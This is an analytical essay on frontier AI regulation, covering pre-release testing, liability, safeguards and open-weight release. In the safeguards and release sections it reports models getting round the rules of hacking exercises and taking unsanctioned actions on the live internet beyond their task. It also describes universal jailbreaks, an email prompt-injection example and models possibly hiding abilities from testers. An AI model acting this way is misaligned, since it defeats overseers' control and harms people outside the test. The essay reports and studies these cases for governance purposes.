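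One answer to the objection that the term flatters companies is that the label is supposed to bring obligations. Under the July proposal, these would include outside tests, reports to a government and perhaps a licence. In 2023, however, companies could have the prestige without the obligations. *Frontier AI Power and the Public Interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, contrasts the "inflationary rhetoric" of that period's policy initiatives with their results, mainly voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and "light-touch" safety institutes. The objection is weaker now that California and New York have both written thresholds for frontier models into law.

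### Did the word change policy?

Maas argues that terms matter in general, because a term can bring an analogy into a debate and a definition in a statute decides whom the law covers. He cites Murdick and others, who found that the definition of "AI research" affects which country appears to be ahead in it. Krafft and colleagues found that policymakers more often define AI by comparison with human performance, while researchers more often define it by technical function. They suggest that the comparison with humans might direct policymakers' attention to future threats. Both findings concern definitions of AI in general, so they make it plausible that the word "frontier" has an effect, but neither study measured one.

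The British case is only weak evidence that adopting the term changed the taskforce's focus. The government committed the £100 million while the taskforce still had its old name, and it said it chose the new name to reflect the team's focus, which suggests that the focus had changed first.

The European Union regulates the most capable models as "general-purpose AI" with "systemic risk", so lawmakers could evidently impose binding duties on these models without calling them "frontier". But the EU differs from the United States and Britain in too many other ways for this to show how the term affected policy in those countries.

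By 2026 the term had become routine in research on AI risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the challenges that frontier AI introduces in each part of risk management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* notes in one sentence that Helfrich has criticised the term, but continues to use it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* extends the term to groups of cooperating AI agents, though it excludes military systems from its study.

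## Why regulate a model before it is released?

A government can check an AI model before release, regulate the people who use it, or leave courts to award damages after it has done harm. Anderljung and colleagues argue for checks before release, largely because it is difficult to keep a deployed model from causing harm, which they call the deployment safety problem.

### The argument in six premises

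Their reasoning is spread over several parts of the paper. In order, it has six premises:

1. Developers cannot fully specify how a model should behave, or make sure that it behaves that way.
2. Users can get round the refusals that developers train into a model.
3. The same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on context that the developer cannot see.
4. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer has not found.
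5. Users and new tools add abilities after release.
6. Some of the resulting harms would be too large to remedy afterwards.

They conclude that developers should have to assess the risks before release and go on assessing them afterwards.

A large language model learns its behaviour from examples and feedback, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. After training, the developer has to test whether the model learned the right thing. Anderljung and colleagues describe reliable control of powerful models as a largely unsolved technical problem, and recent tests suggest that it still is. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules. All five tried to get round the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every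 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some of these actions were expressly prohibited, though breaking the rules of an exercise need not hurt anyone.

A jailbreak is a user's way of getting around a model's refusals. Outsiders can also interfere with a model through the text it reads. For example, an email assistant might treat text in a message as instructions and send the user's private data to a stranger.

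Even if the refusals work, whether a use is harmful can depend on context that the developer does not see while training the model. Much the same text may serve as advertising copy or as part of a disinformation campaign. Someone may alter a photograph of a person with that person's consent, or to harass them. Anderljung and colleagues accept that nearly every attempt to block bad uses also hinders good ones.

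Developers may also not know what to guard against, because particular skills have sometimes jumped as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo called such jumps a "mirage" produced by how researchers score tests. Suppose a test accepts a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent, and its errors are independent, its score on whole answers rises from about 11 to 35 to 90 per cent, so a gradual improvement looks sudden. Anderljung and colleagues reply that people often care about all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure will predict the result. For a regulator, this reply seems strong enough for now, because a jump that researchers can explain afterwards is still one that the developer did not foresee. Better forecasting would weaken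 this reason for regulating before release, and Anderljung and colleagues call for research on it.

A model's abilities also change after release. Users found that models solve problems better when the prompt tells them to reason step by step. Companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, or connect them to search engines and to software that breaks a task into stages. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows that in late 2024 the best such software raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40 per cent over the best model with only basic software.

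The case for regulating a model before release depends most on the premise about large harms. People also misuse laptops and kitchen knives, and the law mostly deals with that after it happens. Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate only models that could cause harms too serious to remedy adequately afterwards. Someone who doubts that such models are coming can accept the other five premises and still prefer to act only after harm occurs.

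If developers overlook some of a model's abilities before release and users add more later, a check before release will miss abilities too. The paper quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do. It accepts this point and describes release to limited groups of users as a key way to learn about a model's abilities and weaknesses. These premises therefore support a gradual release that the developer can reverse more than a single pass-or-fail test.

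### Would rules for particular uses be enough?

The main alternative is for governments to regulate what people do with AI. A medical regulator would set rules for software that reads scans, and a police force would have to meet conditions before using facial recognition. Christina Montgomery of IBM took roughly this position at the Senate hearing in May 2023.

One advantage of such rules is that the regulator knows what the system is for, who operates it and whom its errors would hurt. Another is that people who use the same model to plan holidays need no permission. Developers, by contrast, have to guess in advance how a model will be used, and they are not yet good at it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what a model can do depends on prompts, tools and the systems around it. Most organisations do not systematically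 list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Anderljung and colleagues think rules for particular sectors are valuable but would not cover some severe risks. Developers offer general-purpose models to the public through chatbots and APIs, so many users belong to no regulated sector. The people most likely to do severe harm, such as terrorists, criminals and hostile governments, are the least likely to obey a regulator. A health authority can tell a hospital how to use a model, but it has no power over someone who uses the same model at home to plan a cyberattack. Criminal law forbids the attack, but the police may not find the attacker, or the attacker may be in a country that won't extradite them.

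The authors also expect rules for the developer to help smaller companies. If the developer fixes a dangerous fault in the model, the firms that build products on it don't each have to deal with the fault.

Anderljung and colleagues want rules for both models and their uses, so the disagreement is limited to how likely and how severe harms are when there is no regulated user behind them. A rule about use directly reaches the organisation responsible for a biased hiring tool or a faulty diagnosis. But if an amateur wants to make a pathogen, the developer may be the only organisation that a regulator can reach before the attempt.

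### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024). They argue that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

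Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of misuse that needs no jailbreak. A phishing email says that a deadline is near and asks the reader to open a link. The text is ordinary, and the harm lies in the linked page, which the model never receives. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Disinformation works similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. Even if a model never wrote anything false, a propagandist could use it to summarize news stories accurately and then add the misleading context.

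Some researchers would put most defences where attacks arrive rather than in the model. Email filters, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Since any model can be misused, these researchers would have testers find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They would have policymakers consider marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

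Both sides agree that the developer cannot see the context in which a model is used. Anderljung and colleagues therefore argue for caution before release, since safeguards will be unreliable afterwards, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that examining the model alone will achieve little.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements for or against either do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for part of this. They make an exception for material such as sexual images of children, which is harmful however it is used. They also say that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. This limit matters because one of the dangers in the July paper is a model that evades human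 control, which can happen without a malicious user hiding his purpose.

The proposal for early warning also gives some support to testing before release, because a warning helps defenders most if it comes before attackers have the model.

Later evidence bears on their 2024 claim that information on making pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. The AI Security Institute studied people without a scientific background who wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so the models added to what people could find for themselves. Writing instructions is still far from completing an experiment, but the institute also found that models' advice on failed experiments was up to 90 per cent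 better than that of human experts, so models may ease the laboratory work as well.

### Could courts deal with the harm afterwards?

Under liability, nobody has to predict a model's harms before it is released. A court looks at harm that has already occurred, and a developer whose model causes none pays no damages. The developer, who knows the model best, decides how much care to take and bears the cost of a mistake.

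*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes certifying AI models roughly as the United States certifies types of aircraft, notes that AI firms already face some liability for negligence. It also describes a case from 1937, when the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a medicine for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time inspectors recovered what remained. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

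The comparison favours checks before release, but it only partly fits AI models. A laboratory test could show that the liquid was poisonous to everybody who drank it. No test of an AI model is as conclusive, and much of the harm depends on who uses the model and for what.

Liability for misuse is hard to assign because several parties contribute to the harm. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, a court has to divide responsibility among the criminal, the developer, the company that hosted the model and perhaps the bank. Narayanan and Kapoor call the question "extremely messy" and say that nobody yet understands well how to allocate this liability. They think developers have a moral duty to pay some of the costs, but that the law has no way to make them. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

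The other difficulty with liability is the size of the harm. Few companies could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, and a company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to guard against a loss many times larger. Liability therefore works least well for the rare and very large harms that the July paper is about, and better for smaller, more frequent harms with an identifiable cause. Lawmakers can use both licences and liability, as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in their framework.

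### How well do safeguards hold?

Developers' safeguards are more reliable than they were in 2023, at least for some models, but testers still get past them. The case for checking models before release would be weaker if developers could rely on these safeguards.

The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system whose safeguards it had tested. However, breaking the safeguards had come to take more effort. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one model, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily. Safeguards against other kinds of request were often much easier to get around.

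More capable models were not reliably better protected against attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money that developers put into them. This finding helps the case for regulation, since a rule can require developers to make that effort.

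In 2026 the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety documentation describes more intensive testing of the next model than of any earlier release, including an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of processor time. The company said it would continue the search during deployment and retest after each repair, so it evidently did not expect to have found every jailbreak.

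Outside testing gives some reason to think the extra work helped. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to break four leading models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack in the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. For the first two, the testing found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, an amount that would deter a casual attacker but not a government.

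Even good safeguards on the leading models would only delay the spread of an ability, because other developers can reproduce it more cheaply each year, and some of them will take less care. The AI Security Institute sees this delay as the benefit, since defenders learn what is coming before attackers can easily use it. On this view, regulators should judge a safeguard partly by how long it delays that spread.

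Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, only weeks before the FAR.AI results, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* links the order to a jailbreak, reportedly discovered by Amazon, that let Fable 5 search for security weaknesses. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and argued from marginal risk, saying it gave no more help than other public models did. The company restored access on 1 July after working with the government on better detection.

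Both supporters and opponents of regulation before release can cite this episode. Within three days of release, a weakness came to light that was serious enough for the government to act, which suggests that earlier checks had missed or underrated it. But the government did act after release, and Anthropic could withdraw the model completely because it ran the model on its own systems. It could not have done that after an open release. The remedy was crude, since users worldwide lost the model for 19 days. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but objected to such a procedure as a long-term default.

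### Is release the right moment?

Many more people can misuse a model once it is released, but its developers use it before then. Anderljung and colleagues think that requiring licences only for release may be inadequate. They point out that developers try models on small groups, give them to paid testers and use them inside the company, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also never release a model and use it only to develop other products, and thieves can take a model before release. *Certified Safe* likewise recommends regulation from early development onwards, and lists unapproved use, for instance within the company, among the main obstacles to enforcement.

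According to the news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people in UK cyber tests*, the AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took "unsanctioned action" on the live internet during tests in 2026. The models went beyond the task the testers had given them, and no customer misuse was involved. Developers and outside testers run many such tests before release, so a model can affect people outside the test before the public can use it.

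A second case concerns what a model can do, whether or not it has done it. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back a model called Astra after preliminary tests suggested it might have reached the top level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework. The company was already running a model that it thought might be that dangerous. A law that applied only at release would have given a regulator no say at that point over who inside the company could use Astra or how well the company guarded it.

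Starting earlier does not remove the difficulty, because developers have to run demanding tests to learn what a model can do, and in the British case a test gave the models their opportunity. Lawmakers who require more testing before release would also need rules on how testers contain the models.

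## Should the most capable models be openly released?

Anthropic could not have withdrawn Fable 5 if it had released the model openly. Researchers and companies still disagree about whether developers should be free to release very capable models this way.

### How a capability spreads

Few organisations could afford to train one of the most advanced models of 2023, but running a trained model is cheap, so far more people could afford to misuse one or pass it on to someone who would. Anderljung and colleagues note that frontier models seldom run on consumer hardware, so most people would have to rent computers in the cloud. This obstacle doesn't last long. In *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

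Outsiders can obtain a model's abilities in three ways:

- **Open release.** Anyone with suitable computers can copy the weights and run the model.
- **Reproduction.** Another developer trains a model that performs at least as well. In 2023 this commonly took one to two years, even if the original developer kept its weights private, because many of the best models used simple algorithms and freely available data.
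- **Theft.** Someone breaks into the developer's computers and copies the weights, possibly before the developer has released the model to anyone.

Anderljung and colleagues give five examples of how quickly abilities have spread.

| Original model | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, NVIDIA's generator of photorealistic faces | NVIDIA released it openly in February 2019, and fake social media accounts used its faces later that year | Immediate |
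| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted the weights on several websites | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers trained an imitation called Alpaca | About 3 months |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on a wide range of benchmarks | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures | Other researchers built and openly released OpenFold, a similarly capable model | About 2 years |

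None of these is a clear case of theft, though the LLaMA leak comes closest. It shows that a developer who shares weights with selected people depends on all of them to keep the files private. The paper's evidence for the risk of theft comes from the history of cybersecurity, in which governments and lone criminals have broken into comparably valuable digital assets.

A Stanford team built Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model. Alpaca did not match ChatGPT, and the $600 did not include what Meta had spent on training LLaMA. The case shows that imitation is cheap for someone who already has the weights of a good model. The team later took Alpaca offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but left the code and instructions for rebuilding it on GitHub.

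OpenFold is better evidence that outsiders can catch up through their own work. It needed much less training data than AlphaFold 2 and ran faster. It was also a free tool for biologists, and the authors acknowledge that some of their examples may be beneficial or benign.

### What the July paper asked for

Anderljung and colleagues write that open release "can be an important public good" because it makes AI cheaper to use and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. They did not ask governments to ban it, but they think it "may be prudent" to avoid openly releasing potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier models "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible".

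This is a hedged request for delay, and it applies only to models that might be dangerous. The paper compares it to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company responsible has had time to release a patch. It is harder to say when the delay should end for a model, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. If "safe" means that the safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, nobody in 2023 knew how to achieve it. The delay might then have to last until society could cope with the model's misuse.

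In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation and that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The delay gave the partners some time to prepare, but Z.ai fixed its length in advance, whereas the July paper would have made release depend on showing that it was safe.

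### The case for holding weights back

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes a detailed case for restriction. Its contributors include Anderljung, Schuett and Anton Korinek, who also co-wrote the July paper. It accepts that open release has so far done much more good than harm for most software and AI, but argues that this may not hold for some highly capable models of the near future.

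Open-source software is often safer because many people can inspect the code and report faults. Seger and colleagues give four reasons to expect less of this benefit from highly capable models:

1. Attackers can disable the safeguards, and may be able to add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning.
2. Access to the weights reveals weaknesses that attackers could not easily have found otherwise.
3. Finding a safety fault in a model takes a lot of time and money, and the repair is often difficult.
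4. Developers cannot make sure that repairs reach everyone who uses the model, and because one model serves many purposes, its faults spread into many products.

They add that nobody can undo an open release. A developer that discovers a serious fault can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the fault will keep the old one. Since a company that wrongly holds back a model can still release it later, there is good reason to wait when the possible harm is extreme and the evidence is poor, though waiting also deprives everyone who would have used the model well.

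Open release also makes safety tests less informative. A model that refuses to help with a weapon during testing may help after someone fine-tunes it for a few days. Seger and colleagues therefore want developers to assess what others could turn a model into, as well as how it behaves at release.

They recommend several alternatives to full release, though they acknowledge that these also have shortcomings. A developer can release a model in stages, give researchers and auditors special access, or set up secure collaborations with outside scientists. Giving the public a say in how companies develop and govern AI could spread control more widely. Without full release, a company can refuse access to a researcher whose findings it dislikes, unless a law or contract prevents it, whereas it cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded the weights.

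Seger and colleagues go further than the July paper's "may be prudent". They think some models will be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". They expect that some of these models could become safe to release later, as safety methods improve and society becomes more resilient. They also think governments will need to enforce safety measures through liability, fines or licences when the stakes are high enough.

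### The case for releasing them

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, whom Anderljung and colleagues thank for his feedback, replied in July 2023 with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail or make things worse by concentrating power. This concern applies even if AI is dangerous, because the more powerful the models become, the greater the advantage of the few organisations allowed to hold them, and the more everyone else has to trust those organisations.

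Howard contrasts defending society with "empowering society to defend itself". He would support open development so that everyone has access to the most powerful models and people can work together to understand and counter the harms. Two months earlier, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had argued that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it.

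Open release only partly reduces this concentration of power, because a company with a large data centre can run thousands of copies of a model, while an individual with the same weights may struggle to run one. Equal access also offers little protection when one person can cause a harm that millions of others cannot easily prevent.

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. More than 1,800 people eventually signed it, including the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, Yann LeCun of Meta, Arvind Narayanan, and government ministers from France and Taiwan. The signatories accept that people can abuse open models, but argue that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They call the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive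 at best, dangerous at worst".

The statement gives three main reasons for openness: independent research, public accountability, and lower barriers for new companies. Its signatories say they hold different views on how developers should manage and release open models, so it does not settle the hardest case, a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. The signatories also reject a claim that Seger and colleagues, who recommend openness where it is safe, do not make.

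The argument that open release helps independent research has held up well. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. It adds that organisations can run an open model privately, adapt it to their needs and rely on it not to change, because the provider cannot alter or withdraw their copy. Running a model privately is clearly useful to hospitals and banks with confidential data.

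Some evidence also supports the competition argument. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI $15.17 per task, while Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 would have cost an estimated $6.12 at Z.ai's advertised prices. In a similar comparison, the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28. Lower prices help small companies, but they also help attackers who use models for tasks like these.

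### How much harm does an open model add?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that from existing tools, because a criminal who uses an open model might have managed just as well with a search engine. They said that anyone who warns of a danger should identify the specific threat, establish how serious it already is and what defences exist, and show what open models add. They found that the research at the time was not enough to determine the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

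Governments had to decide what to do without that evidence. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open models for risks without restricting them for the time being. During the department's consultation, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology had called for "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. The NTIA's approach suits a danger that grows slowly enough for officials to notice and respond, but it is much less suited to a sudden jump in ability, because the model that shows the need for restrictions may already be online.

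Estimates of marginal risk also depend on what the new model is compared with. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. Another open model already performed at or near the same level, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier.

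Every company could reason this way, and be right about its own model, while the total risk kept growing. If each of ten successive releases made attackers 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the release before, attackers would end up about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. To notice this, a regulator would have to compare each new model with what people could do at some fixed date, as well as with the latest rival model.

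### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can download an open model too. Anderljung and colleagues accept that AI might eventually help cyberdefence more than attack, if defenders use it to find and patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. A software company has an advantage because it can run the model on its own code before releasing the code.

But a patch protects people only after they install it, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Software companies could reduce this danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, whether or not governments restrict open models.

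Defense looks harder in biology than in cybersecurity. If a model helps someone create a new pathogen, another copy of the model might help scientists design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people. Open release could therefore be reasonable for a model whose main danger is hacking but reckless for one that is good at designing pathogens. This distinction is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which may have both abilities.

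### How far behind are open models?

Open models have mostly trailed the best closed models, whose weights developers keep private. This gap gives people some time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the newest abilities. Researchers measured the gap in several ways in 2026.

| Measurement | Open model tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | The best available on each day from January to May | 4 months on average |
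| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For the general figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because one with a slightly lower score can count as having caught up. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average gap would be six months.

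The true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch AI's index leaves out models without enough public test results. If defenders can use those unreleased models, they have more time to prepare than the published figures suggest.

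It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its newer figure is an improvement for open models. But the gap on Epoch AI's general measure grew from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The gap also varies with the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

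A model only a few months behind the leading ones can still be much less capable. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome in the test, whereas the best models did so for about half of the flaws.

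The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. If so, Kimi K3's developer, like Alpaca's, could copy much of a stronger model's behaviour without acquiring all of its ability.

### Could people misuse the current open models?

In one test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker may need only one success, and if the true success rate were one in ten and attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single success in ten attempts. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas failed attempts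 on a well-defended network would probably attract attention.

The safeguards on these open models were weak. Kimi K3's did not prevent it from attempting any of the attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The testers switched off the safeguards on closed models to measure their full ability, but ordinary users still face those safeguards. For attackers, the gap between open and closed models may therefore be smaller than measured, because they can use an open model's full ability but only part of a closed model's.

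These results come from tests of ability, not from cases of someone using an open model to break into a real network. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI judged that the model probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The evidence therefore supports concern about poorly defended targets more than it supports predictions of catastrophe.

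### What does a short gap imply?

For supporters of restriction, a gap of four to seven months makes the problem urgent. In April 2026 AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability to date, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models had followed four to seven months behind, they would have matched those two between August and November. AISI warns that its results are not a forecast, and Epoch AI's October measurement suggests that open models took longer. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, and six or seven months earlier is January or February, before either of those models appeared.

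The short gap also weakens the case for restriction, because a rule that binds one company or one country may delay the spread of a model's abilities by only a few months. An American law against open release would not have stopped the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI from publishing their weights. Supporters of restriction can reply that even a few months would help if defenders used them to repair software, but they cannot promise a longer delay.

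Defenders of open release can cite the same figures as evidence that restrictions would cost a lot and achieve little. In July 2026, 25 technology companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter warning that premature restrictions would stifle competition and drive innovation overseas, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Many of the signatories have business interests in open models, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out.

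A short gap between closed and open models is also a problem for supporters of open release. Nobody can rely for long on open models being too weak to do serious harm, and any finding of low marginal risk needs frequent review. If a comparable open model will arrive within months anyway, a developer who holds back a dangerous model until then delays users' access by only those few months.

According to The Decoder, the White House favoured targeted bans on particular Chinese models over a blanket ban. A targeted ban could keep American companies from building products on a model, but it would not delete copies people had already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

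## What would a developer have to show before release?

A law that makes release depend on safety must specify what evidence a developer has to produce and how strong that evidence must be. Anderljung and colleagues describe the evidence in four initial safety standards, but they say much less about how strong it must be and leave that mostly to whoever writes the final standards.

### Assessing the model

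The first standard requires a thorough risk assessment that establishes which dangerous capabilities the model has or could have, and how controllable it is.

Testers look for dangerous capabilities by trying to get the model to produce something no user should be able to get from it, such as a design for a new biochemical weapon. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to test during training as well as right after it. Training can take several months, and developers commonly save copies of the model along the way. Testing these copies could reveal a dangerous capability before further training strengthens it or somebody steals the model.

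Controllability is the extent to which a model reliably does what its user or developer intends. Testers can count how often the model invents facts or jailbreaks succeed, but they have a harder time telling whether it can hide its abilities from them. The paper also suggests studying the model's internal workings. If a model represents what a user believes, and this affects what it claims is true, it may be able to manipulate people through their beliefs.

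Under the July paper's rule, a capability counts as dangerous only if its marginal risk is significant. An assessor must therefore measure both what people achieve with the model and what they achieve with other tools.

The paper does not define how large an increase is "significant" or set a baseline date for the comparison. The date matters because many small increases can add up, as with successive open releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a biology test that partly compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. But the framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

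Assessors should also consider society's defences and the benefits of release.

### Outside testers

Under the second standard, outsiders would check the developer's assessment and attack the model themselves. Anderljung and colleagues want them to have experience with the most advanced models, since drawing out a new model's abilities is often an "art". Testers would need enough time and money, and access to the tools that customers will have. They should publish their results or give them to a regulator, while protecting trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. Because developers often update models after release, outsiders should also be able to check changes quickly.

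The paper warns that shallow audits can create false assurance. Suppose a company announces that independent experts examined its model and found no danger, but doesn't mention that they had only three days. Customers and officials may then take fewer precautions than they would have without an audit.

### Four levels of risk

Under the third standard, how a model is released depends on its assessed risk. Anderljung and colleagues offer this scheme as an example and illustrate it with biology.

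| Assessed risk | Biology example | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary-school questions about biology and some secondary-school ones | Release without extra restrictions, though other AI laws still apply |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and draws together scientific literature as well as a person does, but cannot produce new insights | Release, but keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, for example for 12 months |
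| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict the genetic make-up of pathogens that escape vaccine immunity | Release only with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some uses and strict monitoring |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic like COVID-19, and order their manufacture by itself | Do not release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

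To qualify for unrestricted release, a model must be very unlikely to pose severe risks even after users have substantially improved it with new tools and techniques.

The paper would let a developer release a model with a severe danger if the developer can reduce that danger with "sufficiently high confidence", but it gives no figure for that confidence. The decision depends on how well the safeguards work as much as on what the model can do.

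### After release

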